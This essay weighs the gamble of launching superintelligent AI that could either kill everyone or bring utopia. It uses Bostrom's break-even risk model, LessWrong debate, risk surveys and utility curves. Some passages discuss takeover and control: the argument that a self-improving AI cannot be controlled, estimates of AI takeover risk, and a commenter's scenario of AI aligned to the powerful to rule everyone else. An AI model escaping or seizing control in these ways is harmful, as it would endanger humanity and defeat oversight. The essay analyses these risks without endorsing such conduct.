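# The death-or-utopia gamble on superintelligent AI, compared with an ordinary life that ends in death

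## The gamble and the three alternatives it can be compared with

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Some people who expect it think launching it could either kill everyone or give everyone then alive a very long and very good life, free of disease and ageing. Launching it on those terms would be a gamble. People disagree about the odds and about which odds would be acceptable. Some would accept a 50% chance of death, while others would refuse a 10% chance. Much of the disagreement about acceptable odds comes from differing views of the alternative, meaning what will happen if humanity refuses the gamble.

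The disagreement surfaced in May 2025 under a short post on the online forum LessWrong, Katja Grace's *Winning the power to lose* (2025). Grace argued that people who want to go fast on AI and people who want caution are mostly on the same side, because everyone gains from a great future and nobody gains from being dead. The important question is therefore who has the facts right. She wrote that a dog that escapes onto the road has beaten its owner in a contest of power, but whether the dog is better off depends on how safe the road is.

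Adam Kaufman replied in the comments that people who understand the risk equally well can still want different things. Some, he wrote, "would happily take a 50% chance of death" for a 50% chance of superintelligence that serves human interests. Others, he wrote, think this is insane and would not risk a 10% chance of extinction for a 90% chance of utopia.

Logan Riggs accepted the general point but objected to the example. He replied that the choice is not usually between a 50/50 gamble and a guaranteed normal life, and that about 1% of the people anyone knows will die in a given year. He concluded that most people should turn down the 50/50 gamble, and that they should accept a year's delay to utopia if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point. His reply contains two different alternatives to the gamble, and they lead to opposite conclusions.

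### Expected years and break-even risk

Most calculations about the gamble start from expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If value is measured in years of life, a 50% chance of 1,400 further years and a 50% chance of none has an expected value of 700 years. This figure is an average over many imagined repetitions of the gamble, in each of which a person gets either 1,400 further years or none. Humanity would gamble only once, which is one reason some people distrust the method here.

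The figure of 1,400 years comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He supposes that medicine after a successful launch would hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07%. If that chance stays constant at *m*, a person can expect to live 1/*m* more years on average, and 1/0.0007 is a little over 1,400. Without superintelligence, he assumes the average person alive today has 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (about 73) minus the median age (a little over 30).

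Background mortality is the deaths from age, disease and accident that go on without any AI catastrophe. *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023), a page that Our World in Data keeps up to date, puts deaths in 2025 at 63 million in a population of about 8.2 billion. That is just under 0.8%, so Riggs's 1% is rounded up. United Nations projections tabulated by StatisticsTimes (2025) come to about 174,000 deaths a day in 2026, close to Bostrom's 170,000.

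The yearly world death rate, 0.0077, is a fair measure of what people lose by waiting a short time, but the 40 years are a better guide to what they lose by waiting forever. Dividing one by the death rate gives 130 years, which is too long for a life expectancy because the formula assumes a constant risk of death. The real risk climbs steeply with age, and the world population is still fairly young.

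Break-even risk is the highest probability of catastrophe at which accepting the gamble is still as good as refusing it. Write *V* for the value of a successful launch and *R* for the value of refusing. Accepting at a risk of *p* is worth (1 − *p*) × *V*, if death counts as zero, and setting this equal to *R* gives

*p* = 1 − *R*/*V*.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines the same problem for a whole society, where a benevolent planner should decide how high a probability of extinction to tolerate in return for faster economic growth. In both versions, *V* describes utopia and stays the same, while *R* depends on the alternative and can be almost anything.

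### A safe life, never launching, and launching later

The alternative that most favors refusing the gamble is a normal life treated as safe, in which people keep what they have and no deaths are counted. Comparisons of AI development with Russian roulette, which Bostrom rejects, make this assumption, since a player who puts the revolver down walks away in good health. If ordinary life had no end, superintelligence could not lengthen it, so only a better life could justify the gamble. If utopia were twice as good as ordinary life, the break-even risk of death would be 50%. Someone who judges by expected value and refuses a 10% risk must think utopia is less than about 11% better than their current life, because 0.9 × 1.11 is roughly 1.

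The safe life is a false description of the world, because forgoing superintelligence is itself a risky path, as Bostrom says directly. It is easy to believe in the safe life, though, because most healthy people face very little danger over the next few months, and a 50% chance of dying on launch day looks terrible by comparison.

A fairer comparison is with a normal life, which carries the usual risk of death and never leads to utopia. Refusing the gamble is then worth 40 years of life, while taking it at a 50% risk of death is worth 700. Bostrom calculates that the gamble breaks even at a risk of about 97%. A person who refused even a 10% risk on these terms would have to value the 1,400 years in utopia at less than 45 ordinary ones.

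In the remaining alternative, people live normal lives, with the usual background mortality, until a launch some years later at a lower risk. Refusing to launch today therefore preserves much of utopia's expected value. Suppose, for illustration, that a launch today has a 50% extinction risk and that ten years of safety work would reduce it to 20%. With background mortality of 1% a year, about 90% of people alive today would survive the decade. An 80% chance of surviving the launch means that about 72% would reach utopia, compared with 50% if the launch happened today. Including the ordinary years lived in the meantime, waiting is worth about 1,020 expected years, compared with 700 for launching today.

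| Alternative to launching today | Value of refusing, in expected years | Break-even risk of launching today |
|---|---|---|
| A safe life | No limit | 0%, unless utopia is also a better life |
| Never launching | 40 | About 97% |
| Launching in ten years at 20% risk | About 1,020 | About 27% |

The last row depends heavily on the invented drop from 50% to 20%. If the risk stayed at 50% after ten years of work, only 45% of people alive today would reach utopia by waiting, and launching at once would again give them a better chance.

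Never launching can also be hard to distinguish from launching later. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, propose a treaty of unlimited duration, but Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, presumably after a very long delay. Humanity would still get a later launch, but a person who is 50 now would probably die before then, so for them it would be much the same as never launching.

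### Where Riggs changes the alternative

Riggs first notes that the safe option does not guarantee a normal life, because people die every year. But his conclusion would not follow if background mortality were all he added. If superintelligent AI is never launched, people live ordinary lives that end in death without utopia, and the even gamble offers far more expected years than that. He allows that the gamble makes sense for a terminally ill patient who would otherwise die within the year. Most people are not in that position, as he observes, but without a launch they will all die too, over decades rather than within the year.

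The second half of his sentence still supports the conclusion, because it is about *delaying* utopia by a year, which assumes that utopia is still coming. He has moved, without saying so, from never launching to launching later. For that comparison, a yearly death rate of 1% is the right figure to use, because it is the chance of dying during each year of waiting. So the case for most people refusing a 50/50 gamble depends on the chance of better odds later. The low death rate means that waiting adds little risk, but waiting gains nothing unless the gamble's own risk actually falls.

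In the same thread, Yair Halberstadt asked whether Riggs would flip a switch with a 90% chance of killing everyone and a 10% chance of granting immortality, assuming there were no other path to immortality. The assumption removes the option of launching later, so the choice is again between launching now and never launching. Flipping the switch plainly gives more expected years of life. Riggs's gut reaction was "nope!", and he asked Halberstadt to spell out the implication.

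A gut reaction is weak evidence about lifespans nobody has experienced, but many people would share this one, and it suggests that expected years leave out something they care about. Perhaps each further year adds less to a life than the one before, so that a 10% chance of immortality cannot make up for the likely loss of the next few decades. Perhaps they give less weight to years that are centuries away (economists call this time discounting). Or the death of everyone at once may seem worse to them than the same number of separate deaths. Kaufman writes "death" in the first half of his example and "extinction" in the second. A failed launch would cause both, so they have the same probability, but a person's own death is a different loss from the end of humanity.

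The arithmetic so far also counts only people who are alive now. This fits the person-affecting view, which gives moral weight only to people who exist or will exist anyway, not to people who might never be born. Bostrom deliberately adopts this view and leaves the impersonal view, which includes all possible future generations, for other work. Riggs at first assumed it without saying so. When he repeated his trade of one year for one percentage point later in the thread, Michael Dickens replied that it holds only for someone who does not care at all about people not yet born, and Riggs agreed.

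Whether the odds would be better later is a question of fact, and commenters on Grace's post disagree about it in a way that partly supports her. Matthew Barnett, who favours going faster, put the risk that AI directly causes human extinction within 30 years at roughly 4%. He was very sceptical that a one-year pause would meaningfully reduce it, since he thinks safety research depends on feedback from AI in real use. Ryan Greenblatt thought a well-timed two-year pause might cut the risk of an AI takeover by a half or a third. Two people could agree completely about the value of a life and still disagree about those estimates.

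### Why the question is live in late 2026

At the time of the exchange, a commenter, Knight Lee, wrote that there used to be a good selfish argument for wanting superintelligence before one dies of old age, but that it had become far weaker because forecast timelines had shortened so much. Those timelines have since shortened further. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of the automated researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and warns against treating full superintelligence that year as the baseline.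 He also says he has seen no plan likely to make superintelligence go well if it does come then.

If forecasts like these are right, a healthy 40-year-old does not need superintelligence to be rushed, because they would have only a small chance of dying during a pause of a few years. The relevant comparison for them is between launching soon and launching somewhat later.

Estimates of the risk have also become more public. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and its rival OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend), replied that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, as the L.A. Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*,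 in IBTimes, reports that he rates the risk from current models as low but worries about superintelligence that emerges when AI systems improve their own successors. The computer scientist Wendy Hall suspected that some of the messaging could be marketing, as both companies were approaching stock market listings.

Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction much higher, at about half, and likens it to a coin toss. Kaufman's first gamble is therefore close to the one that at least one experienced researcher thinks we face. The Czech technology site SMARTmania reported Irving's estimate in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, drawing on a series of interviews with twelve current and former laboratory staff. The makers of the series concede that they chose people through their own contacts and that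 safety teams are over-represented.

Broader samples give lower numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median answer for extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The audience at the event itself, held at Harvard, had a median near 50% before it began, but they had chosen to come. A survey from December 2024, whose results appeared in September 2026, had a median of 10% and a mean of 18%, with about a tenth of those contacted responding, according to SMARTmania. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that in March 2026 users of the forecasting site Metaculus put human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average, with AI accounting for about three percentage points of that. It also lists the AI researcher Yann LeCun at under 0.01%.

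None of these figures can serve directly as *p* in the break-even formula, because some cover a decade and others the rest of the century, and the researcher surveys include outcomes in which people lose control of their future but stay alive. The range still matters, because the value of waiting depends on the initial risk. A ten-year delay could remove a lot of risk if the risk starts at 50%, but if it starts at 10% and 1% of people die each year, the same delay would barely gain more expected years of life than it lost, even if it eliminated the risk entirely.

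### Two outcomes, one launch, one decision-maker

Kaufman's example and the calculations above allow only two results, utopia or the death of everyone. A real launch could also cure some diseases without affecting ageing, or leave people alive with no say over their future. The example and calculations also treat the launch as a single event, as does Bostrom. He admits that there may instead be a series of gradual advances and deployments, but he expects the main trade-offs to still apply.

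The assumption of a single decision-maker may be the least realistic. "Humanity refuses" means that many companies and governments all refuse together. IBTimes reports that Coxon described Anthropic's staff as locked in a race because they believe no one else will act responsibly. A company that sees its position this way expects that if it refuses, a rival will go first, possibly at worse odds, so refusing would neither prevent superintelligence nor lead to a safer launch later.

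## Launch now or never: Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery

The simplest model in Bostrom's paper leaves out rival companies and later launch dates. Humanity either launches superintelligence today or never does, and a failed launch kills everyone at once. He calls this a go/no-go model, and it gives the 97% break-even risk. The arithmetic is short and correct, and people mostly disagree about its assumptions, above all how long anyone would live after a successful launch.

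### Russian roulette and heart surgery

The paper is partly a reply to people who compare building superintelligence with Russian roulette. Tam Hunt, a lawyer and philosopher, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, made the comparison in the magazine Nautilus in August 2023. They argue that nobody can control an AI that can improve itself. To control it, people would have to explain and predict its choices, and verify those explanations and predictions. Hunt and Yampolskiy think this is impossible with a system far more intelligent than its overseers. In their view, even the safer AI they hope for would be Russian roulette "with a live round in almost every chamber". They want a pause and see no hurry to develop superintelligence.

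Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, uses the same image to make a different complaint, about who is taking the risk. In remarks that Fortune (2026) reported in February, he said that governments were guilty of "a total dereliction of duty" for letting private companies play Russian roulette with every human being. His objection would stand even if the odds were fairly good.

Bostrom replaces the healthy roulette player with a patient who has advanced coronary artery disease. Without a bypass operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but rising risk of death each day. The operation makes death that day much more likely, but if it works, the patient gains many years in better health. It can be sensible for this patient to take a risk that would be mad for a healthy person.

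If, to use invented numbers, a patient has six months to live and a successful operation would give them ten years, the operation is worth having at any risk of death below 95%, because a 5% chance of ten years averages out to six months. Success multiplies the patient's remaining life by 20. In Bostrom's model, success with superintelligent AI multiplies the average person's by 35, which is similar enough for the comparison to fit well.

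The surgery analogy fits less well in other ways. The patient has months to decide, while the average person has decades, during which the odds might improve. A surgeon can also say how many earlier patients died during the operation, but there is no such record for superintelligence because nobody has launched one before. Heart patients risk only their own lives, so the analogy does not answer Russell's objection.

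The two analogies can also mislead people about where the disagreement lies. Suppose that "almost every chamber" means five out of six. The player then has a one in six chance of surviving, and a sixth of 1,400 years is 233 years, almost six times the 40 years the player would get by refusing. Judged by expected years alone, a mortal player offered that prize should pull the trigger. To reach Bostrom's break-even point, the revolver would need 35 chambers and 34 rounds. The number of bullets therefore matters little until it is extremely high, and roulette differs from surgery in the prize and the player's health. Hunt and Yampolskiy may well believe that every chamber is loaded, since they say the control problem has no solution. If so, and if losing control means death, refusing is right however large the prize.

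### Deriving the break-even risk

The break-even risk is *p* = 1 − *R*/*V*, where *R* is the value of refusing and *V* is the value of a successful launch. Bostrom writes out both values explicitly in his formula.

The hazard without superintelligence, *m*₀, is the chance of dying per year. If it stays constant, the share of people still alive after *t* years is *e* to the power −*m*₀*t*, and adding up those shares over all future years gives an average remaining life of 1/*m*₀ years. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 0.025, which gives 40 years. He weights each year by its quality, *q*₀, so refusing to launch is worth *q*₀/*m*₀ quality-adjusted life years.

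After a successful launch the hazard falls to *m*₁ and the quality weight becomes *q*₁, so success is worth *q*₁/*m*₁. Substituting both values gives

*p* = 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁)/(*q*₁ × *m*₀).

If life is equally good in both cases, the quality weights cancel and the fraction on the right is 40/1,400, or 2.9%. The break-even risk is 100% minus that, or 97.1%.

Bostrom bases the 1,400-year figure on the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds, which he puts at 0.05% to 0.08% a year. Those rates give an average lifespan of 1,250 to 2,000 years. Most deaths among 20-year-olds have external causes such as accidents, so he is in effect imagining a world where people no longer age but can still die in accidents. About half of them would still be alive after 970 years. He considers the 1,400-year figure conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections, or store backup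 copies of people's minds.

In a comment under the LessWrong version of the paper, Bostrom conceded that he had picked the figure of 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily. The choice makes little difference here, because once life after success is several times longer than life now, even enormous further gains barely change the break-even risk. An average of 400 years would give a break-even risk of 90%, and a million years would give 99.996%.

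Bostrom's assumed 2.5% annual risk of death is about three times the actual global death rate. This doesn't distort the choice between launching now and never launching, because only the average remaining life of 40 years matters there.

### When a 50/50 gamble fails

Bostrom also considers the case where success adds only 20 years, perhaps because ageing proves untreatable. The average person would then have 60 years left instead of 40, and the break-even risk drops to 33%. At a 50% risk of death, the gamble gives an expected 30 years, so anyone judging by expected years should keep the 40 they have.

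The table gives the break-even risk for someone who now has 40 years left, depending on the length and quality of life after success. The rows for 60 and 1,400 years are Bostrom's, and the others follow from the same formula.

| Years left after success | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |
| 80 | 50% | 75% | 95% |
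| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

A person who values all years equally should accept the gamble only if success multiplies the value of their remaining life by at least 1/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the risk of death. For someone with 40 years left, a 10% risk requires about four and a half extra years. A 50% risk requires doubling their quality-adjusted remaining life, and a 90% risk requires a tenfold increase. A doubling can come from longer life, better life or both, such as 60 years that are each a third better than now. Many people value the thousandth year less than the next one, and they would want much more than a doubling to accept a 50% risk.

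The columns for better lives need some caution because the usual scale for quality-adjusted life years stops at 1, for a year in full health. A healthy person is already close to the maximum, so a life "twice as good" must be better than full health, and studies of illness cannot show whether such a life is possible.

A study that Bostrom cites for another purpose suggests that better health alone would not justify much risk. Researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year they would give up for excellent health, and more than two-thirds would give up a month at most. By that measure, those patients valued excellent health at most 9% more than the health they had, which would justify a risk of death of at most about 8% if they gained no extra years. Most of the case for a 50/50 gamble therefore has to rest on longer life or on goods other than health.

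### Would superintelligence deliver rejuvenation?

The break-even risk is 97% if success would stop people ageing and 33% if it would not. Bostrom describes future treatments that regrow the neurons Alzheimer's patients have lost and kill every tumour cell without the side effects of chemotherapy. He cites a 1999 book on nanomedicine by Robert Freitas, his own book *Superintelligence* and a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. These are proposals and forecasts rather than results from patients. Bostrom does not estimate how likely rejuvenation is, and the go/no-go model treats it as certain if the launch succeeds.

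Adding a probability of rejuvenation helps Bostrom's case at first. Suppose that a successful launch leaves everyone alive but gives them only a small chance of living 1,400 years, and 40 ordinary years otherwise. The 50/50 gamble then breaks even if the chance of rejuvenation is about 3%. Even a serious sceptic about life extension who puts that chance at 5% should accept the gamble if they care only about expected years.

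But at the 3% level, that person would be accepting a 50% chance of dying today, a 48.5% chance of the life they were going to have anyway, and a 1.5% chance of living for centuries. I doubt many people would want this.

 The average comes out level only because the rare success is so long.

Rejuvenation might also come slowly. Bostrom doubts that AI systems just short of superintelligence would cut death rates quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then more time to reach most of the world. He is writing about the period before a launch, but these obstacles would not disappear afterwards. Even if a superintelligence designed a treatment for ageing in a week, doctors would have to wait to see whether it kept 70-year-olds alive to 150, unless they could trust earlier signs in the body that it was working.

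Such a delay matters less to the average person than it seems. If the treatment arrived 30 years after a successful launch, and people died at 2.5% a year until then, just under half would live to receive it, and most of those who died waiting would be old. Averaged over everyone, remaining life would be about 680 years instead of 1,400, and the break-even risk would still be 94%.

Unequal access is a more serious problem. One commenter under Bostrom's post asked why everyone should expect a longer life, and imagined that only 3,000 billionaires received one. That would raise the world's average remaining life by about four hours. In a less extreme case, one person in ten might get 1,400 years while the rest got the ordinary 40. The average would be 176 years and the break-even risk 77%, but anyone who knew they were in the other nine-tenths would be risking their life without gaining any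 extra years. Bostrom acknowledges that a leading country's citizens might benefit more than others, but treats the issue as outside the scope of his paper.

Medicine could also improve without superintelligence, which would make refusing more attractive. Several commenters complained that Bostrom never estimates the chance of this, although he models a sharp fall in death rates before a launch. If people had a 10% chance of reaching the 1,400-year lifespan by other means, refusing would be worth 176 years on average and the break-even risk would fall to 87%. The chance would have to reach about 49% before a 50/50 gamble became a bad bet. Bostrom replied that longevity research has made slow progress. He thinks there is a fair chance that cryonics, which freezes people after death in the hope of reviving them, already preserves them well enough, but hardly anyone signs up for it. He agreed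 that progress on either would be a reason to launch later.

### Survivors, and fates worse than death

The 97% is a limit on the risk that everyone dies, but a misaligned superintelligence, one with goals its makers did not intend, might leave some people alive. Bostrom concludes that the highest tolerable probability of misalignment could plausibly be 100%. This follows from the assumptions. If a misaligned AI ignored people and let them live out their ordinary 40 years, launching it would not reduce their life expectancy. Average life expectancy would not fall either if the AI killed 97% of people and the other 3% lived for 1,400 years, since 3% of 1,400 is 42. The result depends on how the survivors live, and nobody has good evidence about that.

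In a comment on Bostrom's post, LessWrong user cousin_it objected that it left out outcomes much worse than death, such as large numbers of people trapped in permanent servitude. cousin_it thought the most likely route was that powerful people would align AI to themselves and use it to rule everyone else forever. Another commenter replied that machines better than humans at everything would remove the economic reason for servitude. cousin_it answered that the powerful also want to feel dominant, which does not depend on anyone's labour being useful.

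Neither of them gave a probability, but even a small one can matter. Suppose the gamble offers a 50% chance of 1,400 years of utopia, a 49% chance of death and a 1% chance of 1,400 years of misery. If a year of misery is as bad as a year of utopia is good, the misery subtracts only 14 years from an expected value of 700. The gamble becomes worse than refusing only if one year of misery outweighs about 47 years of utopia. Many people would say that it does, at least for torture, and some would say that no amount of happiness could make up for torture. But a world without superintelligence also contains torture and tyranny, so even they would have to judge which path made such fates more likely before refusing.

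Bostrom notes that people whose present lives are poor could rationally accept a higher risk. If someone's present life is a quarter as good as life after success, and success adds only 20 years, their break-even risk is 83% instead of 33%. As the value of present life approaches zero, the break-even risk approaches 100%. A negative value would give a risk above 100%, which is impossible, and Bostrom requires both quality weights to be positive.

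Someone who feels that life is not worth living has reason to be careful with this calculation. The weight *q*₀ covers all the years they would have without a launch, including any in which treatment, money or company made things better, and a bad year is poor evidence about the next 40. The launch would also risk the lives of people who are content with theirs.

### What supporters and critics make of the number

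Some supporters, such as Nicholas Decker, go further than Bostrom. In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Decker argues that extinction is nothing special, because everyone now alive will die anyway and extinction only changes when. He sees superintelligent AI as the only plausible way to avoid death. He accepts that some safety work is worthwhile, but he would rather develop AI at a substantial risk of extinction than stop it entirely. He says that the dead cannot mind being dead, and he believes that everyone alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality.

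Decker offers no survey to support that last belief, and "some risk" could mean 1% or 90%. His description of extinction as a reshuffling also leaves out the years people would lose by dying early. If everyone died today, they would lose 40 years each on average, or roughly 330 billion years of life in total. A reader similarly commented under the essay that bringing deaths forward is a very big deal if only people alive now count. The go/no-go model includes this loss in full. Within the model, a launch at a substantial risk can still be worth it, but only because the possible gain is so large.

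Matthew Barnett, the advocate of faster AI who put the risk of extinction at about 4%, welcomed the paper in a comment under Bostrom's post. He wrote that a pause would probably do grave harm to billions of living people, including his readers' own parents, by delaying medical progress. Someone replied that slowing down research fails to help the sick, which is different from harming them. Barnett answered that if someone held a gun to a surgeon's head to stop an operation, we would say that the patient had been harmed, and he thinks a government that forcibly halts AI development does the same. He admitted that his case depends in large part on the risk being low. He is not relying on the 97% figure, and people who think the risk is 50% would have to defend much stronger assumptions to reach his conclusion.

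Jan Kulveit, a critic in the same thread, objected that the model's sum of quality-adjusted years leaves out other things people want. They want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they can understand. Kulveit added that in Bostrom's version of the surgery, a planner decides when to operate without considering the patient's own preferences. Bostrom replied that a patient can make the final decision and still benefit from an analysis of the trade-offs. He also said that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole of morality, and was working out what one part of a more complicated view implies.

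Another commenter objected to the 97% figure by citing a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that a launch would kill. On that reading, a 97% chance that everyone dies is no worse than a launch certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years. Most people would find the certain killing monstrous. The commenter argued that a 97% chance of killing everyone is worse still for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, because the survivors of the other launch could have descendants.

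Bostrom answered that the model was not meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. It shows only that, under its assumptions, launching at any risk below that raises life expectancy. It leaves out fairness between people and the possibility that each extra year of life matters less than the one before. He added that killing a random part of the population might differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the consequences were the same.

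This is a reasonable defence of the calculation, and the paper says that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. But Bostrom's wording invites the other reading. The table containing the 97% figure is headed "Acceptable AI-risk", and his conclusion says that very high risks "can be worth incurring" to increase quality-adjusted life expectancy. Olle Häggström, who reads the paper as mostly in favour of rushing ahead, wrote that it somewhat shocked people who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk.

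## A coin flip that doubles your remaining life or ends it

Bostrom gets his 97% figure by valuing the thousandth year of a life as much as the next one, but he does not think most people value their lives that way. He writes that few would accept a coin flip that doubles their remaining lifespan on heads and kills them immediately on tails, and that they might refuse even if heads also came with $10,000 or a bonus year of life. For someone with 40 years left, the bonus year raises the flip's average outcome from 40 years to 40.5, so anyone who counted only expected years would slightly prefer that flip to keeping their 40.

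People can also fear gambles that enormously increase their life expectancy. Suppose a button has a 60% chance of killing whoever presses it, a 15% chance of giving them billions of years in utopia, and a 25% chance of doing nothing. Pressing it adds hundreds of millions of years to a person's life expectancy, but someone who fully understands this can still be scared to press it.

People should correct for that fear when they think about launching superintelligence if it is a mistake, like a fear of flying. But if it reflects what they want from their lives, the 97% break-even risk doesn't apply to them.

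### Is the reluctance a mistake?

The economist Bryan Caplan (2018) described a fair coin that gives healthy immortality on heads and instant death on tails. He suspected that almost nobody would flip it, although half of an infinite life is still infinite, and he shuddered at the idea himself. On Econlib in 2008, he had asked what chance of immortality people would demand before risking instant death. He could not easily say that he would accept less than one in three, and he was unenthusiastic even about one in two.

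His readers disagreed widely. In 2008 one would have accepted a 90% risk of death, while another, in their early twenties, would hardly go above 5%. In 2018 a 25-year-old said they would flip the coin without much trouble. These readers chose to comment on an economics blog, so their answers are weak evidence of how many people in general would refuse.

Some of the explanations they offered describe mistakes. Several thought death was infinitely bad, but another reader pointed out that someone who believed this would never drive across the country to see family at Christmas, because driving slightly raises the risk of death. Others suggested loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. What counts as a loss depends on the starting point. Someone who thinks of the next 40 years as already theirs sees tails as a loss. If they remember instead that they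 will die anyway, they may see heads as a rescue.

Caplan gave a better reason in 2008, which was that the people he cared about would suffer more from his death than they would gain from his immortality. That is a sensible reason to refuse a private coin flip, but it applies poorly to superintelligence, because launching it would kill or save his family and friends along with him.

In *Gambling Life for Immortality* (2008), the philosopher Richard Chappell argues that refusing the gamble can be rational. Caplan had assumed that a life is worth the sum of its moments, so an endless life with roughly level happiness would be endlessly good. Chappell replies that people can judge a life as a whole. If most of what someone wants from life fits between the ages of 25 and 80, those years may be worth more to them than all the years after 80. Risking the earlier years for the later ones would then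 be irrational unless the odds were very favourable.

Chappell suggests asking whether you would regret the refusal at 79. If you wouldn't, refusing was probably in your interest, but if you would, your younger self may have been biased towards the near future or short of imagination. This test is a little unfair to the younger self, because by 79 you have already lived the safe years and have only the missed chance of more to think about. Chappell partly corrects for this by also asking whether, on your deathbed, you would be willing to risk losing the last 50 years you had lived, if that were possible.

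In the comments, a reader blamed the reluctance on people's poor intuitions about very large numbers. Chappell answered with a smaller gamble, which Bostrom would later use too. It offered a choice between 40 more years for certain and a chance of 80, with instant death if the gamble failed. Chappell thought the 40 certain years were obviously better at even odds. Another reader asked whether he would also refuse to gamble any short period for twice as long, and Chappell said he would not refuse. He said twenty extra years might be worth more than twenty times as much as one, because they are long enough to raise a family, and in that case he would accept a small chance of getting them.

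The reluctance can therefore be a coherent preference. How much risk such a person should accept in exchange for 1,400 years depends on how quickly the value of additional years declines for them.

### Two curves for the value of a life

Economists can model the value of a life as increasing with its length. If each extra year adds less value than the one before, a person who maximises expected value will be cautious about gambling with their lifespan.

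Bostrom uses a curve with constant relative risk aversion, which means that a person's caution depends on the proportions in a gamble, whatever the number of years at stake. The value of *L* years is

*u*(*L*) = *L*^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ),

where γ sets how strongly the curve bends. At γ = 0 every year counts equally. Bostrom's middle setting is 0.26, which makes value proportional to *L*^0.74. Doubling a life then multiplies its value by 1.67 instead of 2. Someone with this curve refuses the coin flip and would accept a double-or-die gamble only at a risk of death below 40%. The proportions are the same for a day as for a century, so the curve cannot represent Chappell, who would refuse to gamble 40 years for 80 but might gamble one year for twenty.

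This much caution lowers the break-even risk of the launch only slightly. A life of 1,400 years is 35 times as long as one of 40, and 35^0.74 is about 13.9, so the break-even risk is 1 − 1/13.9, or 93%, compared with 97% when every year counts equally. Bostrom's most cautious setting, γ = 0.35, gives 90%. A person would refuse a 50/50 launch only if γ were above about 0.8. Someone can therefore consistently refuse to gamble 40 years for 80 at even odds but accept the same odds for 1,400.

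The result is very different if the curve levels off at a maximum. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that *L* years are worth 1 − exp(−*L*/50). The value reaches half its maximum after about 35 years and never exceeds 1, whereas on Bostrom's curve a long enough life can be worth any amount. On the bounded curve, 40 years are worth 0.55 and 1,400 years are worth almost exactly 1, so the break-even risk is about 45%. A person with this curve refuses a 50/50 launch, even if success would give them a million years.

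| How a person values years | Break-even risk, 40 years against 80 | Break-even risk, 40 years against 1,400 |
|---|---|---|
| Every year equally | 50% | 97% |
| γ = 0.26 | 40% | 93% |
| γ = 0.35 | 36% | 90% |
| Bounded, 1 − exp(−*L*/50) | 31% | 45% |

The person's choice depends heavily on the invented number 50. If it were above about 58, they would accept the 50/50 launch, and at 250 they would accept a risk of up to 85%. They would refuse a 10% risk only if the number were about 17 or less. Whatever the formula, someone who refuses a 10% risk of death for a chance at 1,400 years of life because later years matter less must think that the next 40 years hold at least nine-tenths of the good in all 1,400.

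The illustration also treats 40 and 1,400 years as certain. If people instead die at random at a constant yearly rate, as in the go/no-go model, the bounded curve gives a break-even risk of 54% rather than 45%. The risk is higher because refusing is now a gamble too, as some who refuse will die long before their 40 years are up. A 50% risk lies between the two figures, so whether this person accepts the coin flip depends on a fairly technical choice about how to model ordinary death. Bostrom's curve gives 93% under either assumption.

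A cautious person can also adjust how much weight they give the probabilities, rather than how much they value the extra years. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe a theory of this kind by the philosopher Lara Buchak, in which a cautious person gives extra weight to a gamble's worse outcomes. Suppose someone squares the chance of success, so that they treat 50% as 25%. They would refuse to double their remaining life at any risk of death above 29%, but would accept a risk of up to 83% for 1,400 years. Even a fairly strong general aversion to risk therefore does not justify refusing the 50/50 launch, unless the extra centuries are worth much less than they seem.

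### What surveys can measure

Health economists have asked many people to choose between safe and risky lives, usually to measure how bad an illness is. In a standard gamble, a person imagines living with an illness for a fixed period, or taking a treatment that either restores full health for that period or kills them at once. The researcher varies the odds until the person finds the two options equally good. If that happens at a 10% risk of death, the illness gets a score of 0.9. *Health economics and health preference concepts to orthopedics practitioners* calls the standard gamble the most accurate way to measure preferences.

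A time trade-off removes the risk. *Patient and general population values for luminal and perianal fistulising Crohn's disease* describes a typical version. Patients and a sample of the general population imagined living for ten years with a form of Crohn's disease, a chronic bowel disease, and then dying. They chose how much of that time they would give up to have full health for the rest, using a list of options from nothing to all ten years. Someone who gave up two years scored the disease at 0.8.

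Matza, Boye and colleagues (2015), in *The time horizon matters*, used both methods to have members of the British public rate three states of osteoarthritis, over either ten years or the number of further years each person expected to live. In the first phase, 80 people did the ten-year tasks, and 35 of them also did the life-expectancy tasks. In the second phase, all 101 did both. Scores tended to be lower when people considered the rest of their lives.

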